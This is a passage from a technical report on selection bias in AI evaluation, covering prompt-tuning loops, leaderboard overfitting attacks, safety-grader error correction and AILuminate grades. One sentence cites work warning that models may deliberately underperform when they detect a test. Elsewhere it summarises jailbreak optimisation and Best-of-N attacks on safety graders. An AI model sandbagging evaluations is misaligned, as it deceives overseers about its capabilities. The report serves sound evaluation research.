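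Variants of the same prompt reduce these counts further. If prompts come in groups of ten variants and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Programs now tune prompts in long loops, writing a new prompt, scoring it, keeping it if it does better, and repeating. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how misleading the scores become in a loop that improves the instruction a language model receives before each task.

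1. Score the current instruction on a selection set of $n$ items.
2. Show a language model the instruction and four mistakes, and ask it for four rewrites.
3. Score the rewrites on the same $n$ items.
4. If the best rewrite beats the current instruction, put it in its place.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 generations.

The held-out accuracy came from another 600 items that never influenced the loop. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In most runs, the same small Qwen model did the task and wrote the new instructions.

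Most of the rewrites did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. When the difference in accuracy is measured on 16 items, a standard error of 7.9 points is typical of these tasks. With that error, a rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by 7.9 points will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of about 4 points when accuracy has really fallen by about 8. With 256 items, the standard error is 2 points and the loop would almost never accept this rewrite.

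Hu and Tang also extend the formula for the best of $K$ equally good options to options that really differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, and $e$ the standard error of the noise that is specific to each rewrite. On fresh items, the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite is too high by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. With four rewrites, $s=7$ points and $e=5.6$ points, which is realistic for 16 items, this comes to 3.6 points. With 256 items, $e$ falls to 1.4 points and the bias to 0.3. Sixteen times as many items would reduce the bias only fourfold if all the rewrites were equally good. Here it falls about twelvefold, because the real differences between rewrites increasingly decide which one wins.

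The formula applies to the best rewrite before the loop decides whether to accept it. For changes accepted in the first generation with 16 items, Hu and Tang's full calculation gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. For individual combinations of model and task, the calculation was off by several points.

### The pre-registered results

Hu and Tang wrote down their design and five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. They drew 600 new held-out items and took the mistakes shown to the rewriting model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each acceptance rule and set size. The table shows the loops that accepted any measured improvement. "Excess" is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, in percentage points, and "real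 gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

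The main hypothesis was that the excess would shrink with a larger selection set. The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and just short of significant on Banking77 ($p=0.058$).

The other four hypotheses had less support. A larger selection set produced larger real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K. Exploratory runs had suggested that a loop with 16 items would make the Banking77 instruction worse than the original, but the new runs ended only 0.6 points below the original, with a standard error of 0.7, while their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points.

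The last two hypotheses concerned stricter acceptance rules. One rule used pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepted a rewrite only if its probable true effect was positive. The other chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, real accuracy in the loops with these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points lower than in the simple loops, but neither difference was statistically significant.

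Hu and Tang also tried a conventional significance test, which, like the Ladder, responds only to clear improvements. For the 1.5B model on TREC with 16 items, it reduced the excess from 17.3 to 5.9 points. But it accepted only two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 for the simple rule, and the real gain fell from 13.7 to 6.3 points. With so few items, even a large improvement rarely passes such a test.

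Reusing the same items may make the loop accept fewer changes, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score and later rewrites have to beat it. In an exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items, loops that drew new items in every generation accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, against 21.3 with reused items. With three runs each, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that fresh items matter more for measuring the final score than for each step of the search.

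These results are compatible with the reassuring evidence from image classifiers. A loop with 20 generations tests up to 80 rewrites. If all 80 were equally good, with an accuracy near 50% and independent errors, the best score would be about 30 points too high on 16 items, 7.6 on 256 and 1.2 on 10,000. Hu and Tang's measured excesses are smaller than the figures for 16 and 256 items, even though each rewrite built on earlier results. The small selection set can therefore explain the large excess without any special effect of adaptive reuse.

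### Competent starting points and two prompt optimisers

The main study used older Qwen models and started from a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. Hu and Tang therefore also ran the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already competent. With a selection set of 16 items, scores on that set rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, selection-set scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

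They then tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA has a language model study mistakes and revise the prompt, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions. Both reuse a validation set throughout the search and return the candidate that scores best on it. The table compares the gain on this validation set with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

| Program and task | 16 items: measured gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: measured gain | 256 items: real gain |
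|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this criticism does not apply to them. The small validation set was bad for reporting but did not hurt GEPA's search. Each candidate was scored on fewer items, so GEPA could try many more candidates. In a longer comparison with equal budgets, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 validation items and nine with 256, and the real gains were similar. MIPROv2 tried about the same number of candidates with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

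Two other studies found the same kind of gap. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) ran a loop that repeatedly changed how a question-answering system retrieves evidence and uses its memory. The loop used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to judge them. Its average validation gain reached 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 test examples was smaller. The gap was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), where 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation items, three did worse on the test items. The optimiser had instructions not to reuse scenarios from the examples it saw, which may have limited the overfitting.

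### Scoring the start and the end on unused items

Hu and Tang's remedy is to score only the original and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a 20-generation loop with 16 items uses to score rewrites.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain measured by the loop was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Measuring the gain on the 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the error to 5.7 points. But the real gain averaged 6.2 points, so a single estimate can easily show a gain where there was none. With 128 unused items the error was 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred unused items.

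An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. With 256 selection items, the tuning loop's own figure was 1.8 points too high on average, but its root-mean-square error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an audit on 64 unused items. A team with a large selection set and a small audit set should therefore publish both figures, as Hu and Tang recommend, and include the standard error of the audit figure.

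They also tried a correction that needs no new items and shrinks each accepted gain according to how much the rewrites' scores differ beyond what noise would produce. This removed most of the average bias but left errors of up to 8.5 points for some combinations of model and task, because reusing the items shifts the scores of all the rewrites together.

### Tuning loops for safety graders

None of Hu and Tang's tasks concerned safety, but researchers already use similar loops for safety graders. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) tune the system prompt of a guardrail, a language model that blocks or allows messages. They aim to minimize false alarms while keeping the false-safe rate, the share of attacks the guardrail misses, below a chosen limit.

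Their simpler procedure writes 20 prompts using training data, then tests them on separate certification data. It accepts a prompt only if an upper confidence bound on its false-safe rate, adjusted for the 20 attempts, is below the limit. A second procedure runs for 20 iterations and lets the certification results influence later prompts. To prevent overfitting, it restricts this feedback with a variant of Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout that rounds the hidden results coarsely instead of adding noise to them.

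Jawad and colleagues kept a third set of data for the final test, and every accepted prompt stayed within its limit on that set. The simpler procedure found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 tests on prompt injection (hidden or disguised instructions that try to take over a model), while the second procedure found one in all 12.

With small certification sets, these methods tend to accept nothing. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 40 attacks and allows a 10% chance of a wrong certificate. Even a prompt that catches all 40 attacks has an upper bound of 12.4% on its false-safe rate, so it cannot meet a 10% limit. To meet it, the prompt would have to catch every attack in a set of at least 51. The guarantee also covers only one kind of error at a time, and Jawad and colleagues leave policies with several categories as an open problem.

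### Many ways to be best

The original Ladder works because a single score can beat its record by a clear margin only a limited number of times. It cannot solve the problem that arises when users can weight several criteria as they like, because a submission that is mediocre under one weighting may be the best so far under another. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows how much this weakens the Ladder's protection.

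They give an example with two criteria and three models, submitted in order. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Model | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second model beats the first by 0.1 with equal weights. The third model beats both others by at least 0.3 with all the weight on criterion 2. Each new model therefore sets a record by at least 0.1 under some weighting, although the third is no better than the first under equal weights.

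Frontier capacity is the largest number of models that can set such records one after another. Write $b_t$ for the list of losses of the $t$-th model, and $\gamma$ for the required margin. A sequence $b_1,\dots,b_m$ qualifies if, for every model after the first, users can choose a weighting $w_t$ with

$$w_t\cdot b_s-w_t\cdot b_t\ge\gamma\quad\text{for all } s<t.$$

The frontier capacity at margin $\gamma$ is the length of the longest qualifying sequence. If users can choose only one weighting, this capacity is at most $1+1/\gamma$, or 11 for a margin of 0.1. If they can choose any weighting, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria at a small fixed margin.

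An attacker can use each record to learn about the hidden items. In Allouah and Duchi's proof, the attacker prepares a long sequence of models, each designed to be the best under a weighting chosen in advance. The attacker also makes each model's losses depend slightly on how well a list of guesses matches the hidden data. Because each new model is the best under its weighting, the published record shows how good the guesses were. The attacker can then combine the successful guesses, as in the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard.

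For $k$ submissions and $d$ criteria, with a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of failure, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows as

$$n\sim\begin{cases}\log k & \text{for a fixed number of criteria } d,\\[1ex] \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k.\end{cases}$$

If the number of submissions $k$ rises from 100 to 10,000, $\log k$ doubles and $\sqrt{k}$ grows tenfold. The number of test prompts needed to answer $k$ arbitrary questions that depend on earlier answers also grows as $\sqrt{k}$, even with the best protective methods. With enough criteria, tracking only the best submission therefore does not improve this growth rate. The rate stays the same even if the benchmark's developers name only an approximately best model and publish no scores. The theorem does not specify the constants, so developers cannot use it to calculate how many prompts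 they need.

The Frontier Ladder extends the Ladder to several criteria. It keeps a list of models' losses and, for each submission, looks for the weighting of the criteria under which the new model improves most on that list. It then compares this improvement with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison. If the improvement exceeds the threshold in this noisy comparison, it adds a noisy copy of the new model's losses to the list. Otherwise the list stays the same. It uses this list to answer users' requests.

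Checking only the weighting that a user has just requested would not be enough. Suppose the list has a model with losses of 0 and 1, and a new model has losses of 1 and 0. If the user has put all the weight on the first criterion, the new model looks useless, but it is the better one on the second. The Frontier Ladder achieves logarithmic growth for a fixed number of criteria, though the required test set can still grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods could work at realistic sample sizes.

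### Attacks on four benchmarks

To test whether the problem arises on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They divided the items not used to plan the attack into a reused part and a held-out part. The attacker chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of random routers, each sending some prompts to one model and the rest to the other. After seeing the feedback, the attacker combined successful routers into a final one by majority vote.

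The trials compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's result only if it set a new overall record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's result on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused items but not on the held-out items. The table shows how often false winners occurred in 250 trials per benchmark.

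| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, single score | False winners, Pareto feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 61.2% | 100.0% |
| Average | | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

LiveBench had the fewest reused items, and even single-score feedback produced many false winners on it, with only 2,048 submissions instead of the 32,768 used on the other benchmarks. HELM Lite had the most items, a few thousand, and the most criteria, ten. The attack almost never produced a false winner there with single-score feedback, but it did in nearly every trial with Pareto feedback.

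Requiring a clear improvement reduced false winners, but less so when there were several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum improvement of half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate to 8.4% for the single score and 66.8% for Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but could also hide real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Ordinary developers try far fewer versions and want them to work on new data. But much of the evidence that reuse is harmless, including the Kaggle competitions, comes from benchmarks with a single score, so it doesn't show whether reuse is also harmless for benchmarks with many criteria.

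### What separate hazard scores add

A safety report with twelve hazard scores lets readers apply any weighting they like. Allouah and Duchi's lower bounds cover such reports, because anyone can calculate a weighted score from the separate ones. A benchmark could reveal much less by announcing only clear records on individual hazards. The frontier capacity is then

$$1+d\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\gamma}\right\rfloor,$$

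or 121 for twelve hazards and a margin of 0.1. This grows only in proportion to the number of hazards, so the test set needs to grow as $\sqrt{k}$ only when there are about as many hazards as submissions. However, developers would no longer learn where a new version had become worse.

Scoring each hazard separately also makes it more likely that a version will set a record by chance. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions. The tenth has a 10% chance of the best overall score so far. If errors on different hazards are independent, it has a 72% chance of the best score so far on at least one of the twelve hazards ($1-0.9^{12}$). A developer who keeps a change because of such a record is running a loop like Hu and Tang's.

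Tuning each hazard separately can also bias the overall score. Suppose a developer compares ten filter settings on twelve hazards, with 1,000 prompts per hazard, and every setting has a true violation rate of 2% on each hazard. If the developer picks the one setting with the best overall score, the measured overall rate will be about 0.2 percentage points too low, assuming independent errors. If the developer instead picks the best setting for each hazard, the measured rate will be almost 0.7 points too low, about a third of the true rate. The bias is larger because each choice uses only 1,000 prompts instead of 12,000.

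Neither Hu and Tang nor Allouah and Duchi tested a safety benchmark, so applying their results to hazard scores is an inference. The inference is well supported for a program that tunes a grader prompt on a few dozen labels, because this closely resembles the loops Hu and Tang studied. It is weaker for a company that submits a handful of chatbot versions a year to a large hidden test. Such a company makes far fewer choices than an attacker with thousands of routers, and the most important factor is how strongly its developers react to small changes in individual scores.

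Hu and Tang's remedy also applies to hazard scores, but 64 unused items are too few when violations are rare. With a true violation rate of 2%, 64 prompts produce about one violation on average, and even if none occur, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 4.6%. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs at least 299 independent prompts for a model with a true rate of 1% to have less than a 5% chance of producing no violations. Meeting that standard for each of twelve hazards would take nearly 3,600 unused prompts for every release.

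## Rankings, absolute thresholds and the direction of error

Few teams can set aside thousands of unused prompts for every release, and not every use of a safety score requires them. A customer choosing between two chatbots only needs their scores to be in the right order, but a company that has promised not to release a chatbot with a violation rate above 2% needs an accurate estimate of that rate, or at least one that isn't too low.

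Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a leaderboard on 1 December to help users choose a model. The leaderboard combines five evaluations into one score for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. If every score were two points too high, users would still make the same choice.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI serves the second purpose. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, developers set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to release a model by checking it against them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations. A developer could include an estimate of selection bias in that margin if the criterion is a number. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety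 Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

### Why rankings are more robust

Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set rarely changed how their models ranked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point about ImageNet. A classifier's ImageNet score is a poor guide to its error rate on other images, but classifiers that score higher also tend to do better on other images.

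The same holds for scores from language-model graders. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI agent. Three graders scored the results out of ten, where eight meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The three sets of scores put the models in broadly similar order, but the number averaging at least eight was zero, one or two, depending on the grader. The order was uncertain at the top, since two graders put Claude Opus 5 first but GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined average.

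A ranking can be correct without showing whether even the best model is safe enough. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt defeats a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against the first model and 12 against the second. The first is clearly better, but judging whether its safeguards are adequate requires the absolute rate.

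### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Selection bias inflates the chosen option's score on whatever the team selected for, so in a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look more dangerous. Suppose evaluators try 16 prompts on 50 hacking tasks and report the best result. If the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt, and the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 41%. The company may then add safeguards it did not need, but it is unlikely to miss a danger that these prompts could reveal, because the highest measured score is, on average, at least as high as the true success rate of the best prompt tried.

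This protection does not cover prompts nobody tried. In an exploratory study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its jailbreak prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five optimisation steps. That study concerned harmful behaviour rather than capability, but a gap of this size would far exceed the 11 points of selection bias in the example. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. Subtracting the selection bias from a capability score would therefore remove a cautious error, which overstates capability, but leave the dangerous errors that understate it.

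The overstatement is no longer cautious when the company uses the score as a baseline. Suppose the company adds a safeguard and retests the winning prompt on 50 fresh tasks. The prompt's success rate will fall from 41% to about 30% even if the safeguard does nothing. To measure the safeguard's effect, the company should run the prompt on the fresh tasks both with and without it.

Selection bias makes safeguards look safer than they are. Suppose a company requires a failure rate of at most 2% and tests ten filters on 1,000 prompts, and every filter's true failure rate is 3%. Any one filter has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is more than a quarter.

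### The correction for grader error

Tuning a grader on the labels used to measure its errors makes its error rates look too low. The effect on the tested system's score depends on which error rate is too low. Let $t$ be the system's true unsafe rate, $a$ the grader's false-safe rate and $b$ its false-unsafe rate. The grader flags the unsafe responses it catches and the safe ones it gets wrong, so the observed unsafe rate is on average

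$$o=t(1-a)+(1-t)b.$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction

$$t=\frac{o-b}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

Suppose a chatbot has a true unsafe rate of 2%, and its grader has a false-unsafe rate of 1% and a false-safe rate of 20%. The observed rate is $0.02\times0.80+0.98\times0.01=2.58\%$. If tuning has led the team to believe that the false-safe rate is only 5%, the corrected estimate is

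$$\frac{0.0258-0.01}{1-0.05-0.01}=1.7\%,$$

so the chatbot looks safer than it is. Underestimating the false-unsafe rate has the opposite effect, because the team mistakes some false alarms for real violations. The table shows the corrected estimate for four combinations of beliefs about the same grader.

| Believed false-safe rate | Believed false-unsafe rate | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
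| 20% (correct) | 1% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1% (correct) | 1.7% |
| 20% (correct) | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

An error of half a point in the false-unsafe rate moves the result about twice as far as an error of 15 points in the false-safe rate. If the team believes the rates are $a'$ and $b'$, its estimate is off by exactly

$$\frac{(1-t)(b-b')-t(a-a')}{1-a'-b'}.$$

The false-unsafe error is multiplied by the share of safe responses and the false-safe error by the share of unsafe ones. At a true unsafe rate of 2%, a point of error in the false-unsafe rate therefore counts 49 times as much as a point of error in the false-safe rate. At 20%, which is plausible for a chatbot under attack, it counts four times as much.

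The direction of the final error therefore depends on how the team chose its grader. MLCommons prioritized a low false-safe rate when it chose AILuminate's ensemble. If a team chooses this way and measures error rates on the same labels, it will probably understate the false-safe rate more than the false-unsafe rate, and the corrected score will tend to overstate safety. A team that chooses for overall accuracy on mostly safe responses may understate both rates. For a chatbot with few violations, the false-unsafe error can then outweigh the false-safe error and make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

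Without the correction, a raw score is biased, and Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. In this notation, the raw unsafe rate is too high when $t$ is below $b/(a+b)$ and too low when $t$ is above it. For the grader in the example, this threshold is 4.8%, so chatbots with a true unsafe rate below 4.8% look less safe than they are, and those with a higher rate look safer.

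### How many labels the correction needs

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the team has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. In the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n}+\frac{t^2a(1-a)}{m_u}+\frac{(1-t)^2b(1-b)}{m_s}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of graded responses, and $m_u$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of human-labelled unsafe and safe responses.

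With 12,000 graded responses and 200 labels, 40 of them unsafe, the example's standard error is 1.0 percentage points, half the 2% unsafe rate being estimated. About 94% of the variance comes from the last term. The 160 safe responses contain 1.6 false alarms on average, and there is a 20% chance that they contain none. In that case the team would estimate a false-alarm rate of zero and, even with the right false-safe rate, would put the chatbot's unsafe rate at 3.2% instead of 2%. With 2,000 safe labels, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

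Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between safe and unsafe responses to make the interval as short as possible. Here the best ratio is about 12 safe labels for every unsafe one, because at a low violation rate most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. This may surprise a safety team, which would tend to look for more unsafe responses.

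Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the same equation into a release test in *Noisy but Valid*. Suppose the true unsafe rate must be below 3%. With the example's error rates, a chatbot at that limit would have an observed rate of 3.37%. The test subtracts a margin from this figure for sampling error, including the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, so that a chatbot at the limit has about a 5% chance of being approved. With 40 unsafe and 160 safe labels, the highest passing observed rate is 2.05%. The chatbot with a true rate of 2% will probably fail, because its observed rate averages 2.58%. With 2,000 safe labels, the highest passing observed rate rises to 2.8%, and the chatbot will probably pass.

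Tuning can undo this protection by making the false-safe rate look lower than it is. If the team believes the rate is 5% when it is really 20%, the observed failure rate that corresponds to a true rate of 3% rises from 3.37% to 3.82%. Leaving aside the margin for sampling error, a chatbot with a true failure rate of almost 3.6% would then meet the rule. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate validation set for choosing the grader, or a correction for multiple comparisons if the team has to reuse its labels. They also caution that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare.

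### When a grader's errors differ between systems

If a grader has the same error rates for two chatbots, A and B, their observed rates differ by

$$o_A-o_B=(1-a-b)(t_A-t_B).$$

If the grader's error rates $a$ and $b$ are the same for both chatbots, the order is right as long as $a+b$ is below 1, even if nobody knows the rates. If the rates differ, the order can be wrong. For example, the false-unsafe rate might be 3% for A and 1% for B, perhaps because A discusses dangerous topics at length before refusing. With a false-safe rate of 20% for both, A's true unsafe rate of 1% would appear as 3.8% and B's 2% as 2.6%, so the safer chatbot would rank second.

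Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. For biology, one grader's $1-a-b$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models could put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The correction divides by $1-a-b$, which is small for a poor grader, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring $1-a-b$ separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

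Some researchers have to use shared error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's similarity judgements on 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews. The intervals include the uncertainty in those error rates, but the paper notes that the method assumes the rates are constant across all pairs.

Alternatively, people can label a random sample of each chatbot's own responses. The team takes the unsafe rate from these labels and adds the grader's rate on all responses minus its rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a weighted version of this method stayed reliable when error rates differed between models. But the method saves few labels when violations are rare. For the chatbot in the example, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.0 points, and the unweighted adjustment reduces it only to about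 0.8.

Attacks on a chatbot can change the grader's errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with over 6,000 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and combining them did not fix this. The researchers had labelled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The result therefore applies to hard cases, and accuracy on a whole benchmark would be higher.

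The errors still changed which attack looked strongest. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and succeeds if a grader flags any response. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause this reversal. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses.

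Error rates may not carry over to a new safety policy either. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 graders mostly applied their default standard of what was unsafe even when the written definition differed from it. Weng and colleagues had found that verdicts shifted accordingly when a strict policy was replaced with a lenient one, but they tested only four graders. A team that changes its policy should therefore remeasure the error rates.

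### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate uses both kinds of standard. Four of its five grades depend on the ratio of a chatbot's violation rate to the reference system's, and the top grade has an absolute limit.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
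| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the relative grades soften the effect of grader error, because the reference system's score has the same bias. This is only partly true, since false alarms add a similar amount to the chatbot's rate and the reference system's rate, and so pull their ratio towards 1. This can change the grades even when the ranking stays correct. Suppose the grader's two error rates are both 5% and the reference system's true rate is 6%. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% should get "Very Good", but its observed rate is 6.8% and the reference system's is 10.4%, so it gets "Good". A chatbot with a true rate of 20% should get "Poor" but gets "Fair".

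The absolute limit has no such protection. With a false-unsafe rate of 1%, even a perfectly safe chatbot would have an observed rate of about 1%, ten times the limit for "Excellent". People could remove the false alarms by checking every flagged response, about 310 of 12,000 for the earlier chatbot with a true rate of 2%. But the grader would also have passed 48 unsafe responses, and a random check of 500 of the almost 11,700 passed responses would find only about two of them.

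### No violations in 1,000 prompts

Even a perfect grader cannot confirm a rate of 0.1% with a small test. If a chatbot violates the standard on a share $t$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-t)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$t=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that produces no violations on 1,000 prompts could therefore still have a true violation rate of almost 0.3%, three times the limit for "Excellent". If the grader misses 20% of violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.37%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no violations.

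AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, so a chatbot can earn "Excellent" overall with up to 12 violations. With exactly 12, its true violation rate could be as high as 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, the chatbot would need six or fewer violations. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.15% has a 9% chance of earning the grade by luck.

Grades for single hazards are much less certain, because each is based on 1,000 prompts and "Excellent" allows at most one violation. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.3% on a hazard has a 20% chance of earning "Excellent". If it has this rate on all twelve hazards, it will probably earn "Excellent" on at least one.

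Nested cross-validation cannot help here, because it only divides existing responses in different ways. If 1,000 responses contain no violations, the rate is zero in every outer fold, and so is the average. The upper limit is still 0.3%. Although the outer loop can remove the optimistic bias from choosing among safeguards, it cannot show how the chosen safeguard would handle a kind of failure missing from the data.

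The direct solution is to test more prompts, but a team can also concentrate them where it expects violations. Suppose that every violation comes from one tenth of all requests. If the team tests 300 prompts from that tenth and finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1% for that tenth and 0.1% overall. Sampling from all requests would take ten times as many prompts to reach the same overall bound. However, the overall bound depends on the assumption that the other nine tenths are safe, which these 300 prompts cannot test.

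## What an outside auditor can verify

A report of no violations in 1,000 prompts is weaker evidence if the company tested 20 systems and published only the best one. Readers rarely know whether that happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) warns that people outside the leading AI companies cannot reliably check those companies' safety and security claims. Every remedy for selection bias requires information or control that normally belongs to the company.

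| Remedy | What the auditor needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | The tuning code, the labels and permission to rerun the tuning | The company leaves some of its choices outside the loop |
| Sealed test | Control of the items and a system frozen before scoring | The company sees the items or reports only its best attempt |
| Statistical correction | A complete list of candidates, with each one's score on every item | The correction is too small |
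| Tolerating reuse | A credible count of past evaluations and a record of what the developers learned from them | Nobody can say how large the bias might be |

Nested cross-validation is easiest to audit when it is applied to a panel of finished graders, because an auditor can repeat the calculation from a table showing which responses each grader got right. The table contains only ones and zeros, so the company can share it without revealing any weights or prompts.

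But the auditor can't tell whether the table is complete. In the earlier example with three grader prompts, prompt A got 183 of 200 responses right and the nested total was 179. If the company deletes prompt B from the table, A has the highest score in every round and the nested total rises to 183. The auditor would calculate that total correctly and have no way to tell that the deletion had removed the correction.

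### An undisclosed number of attempts

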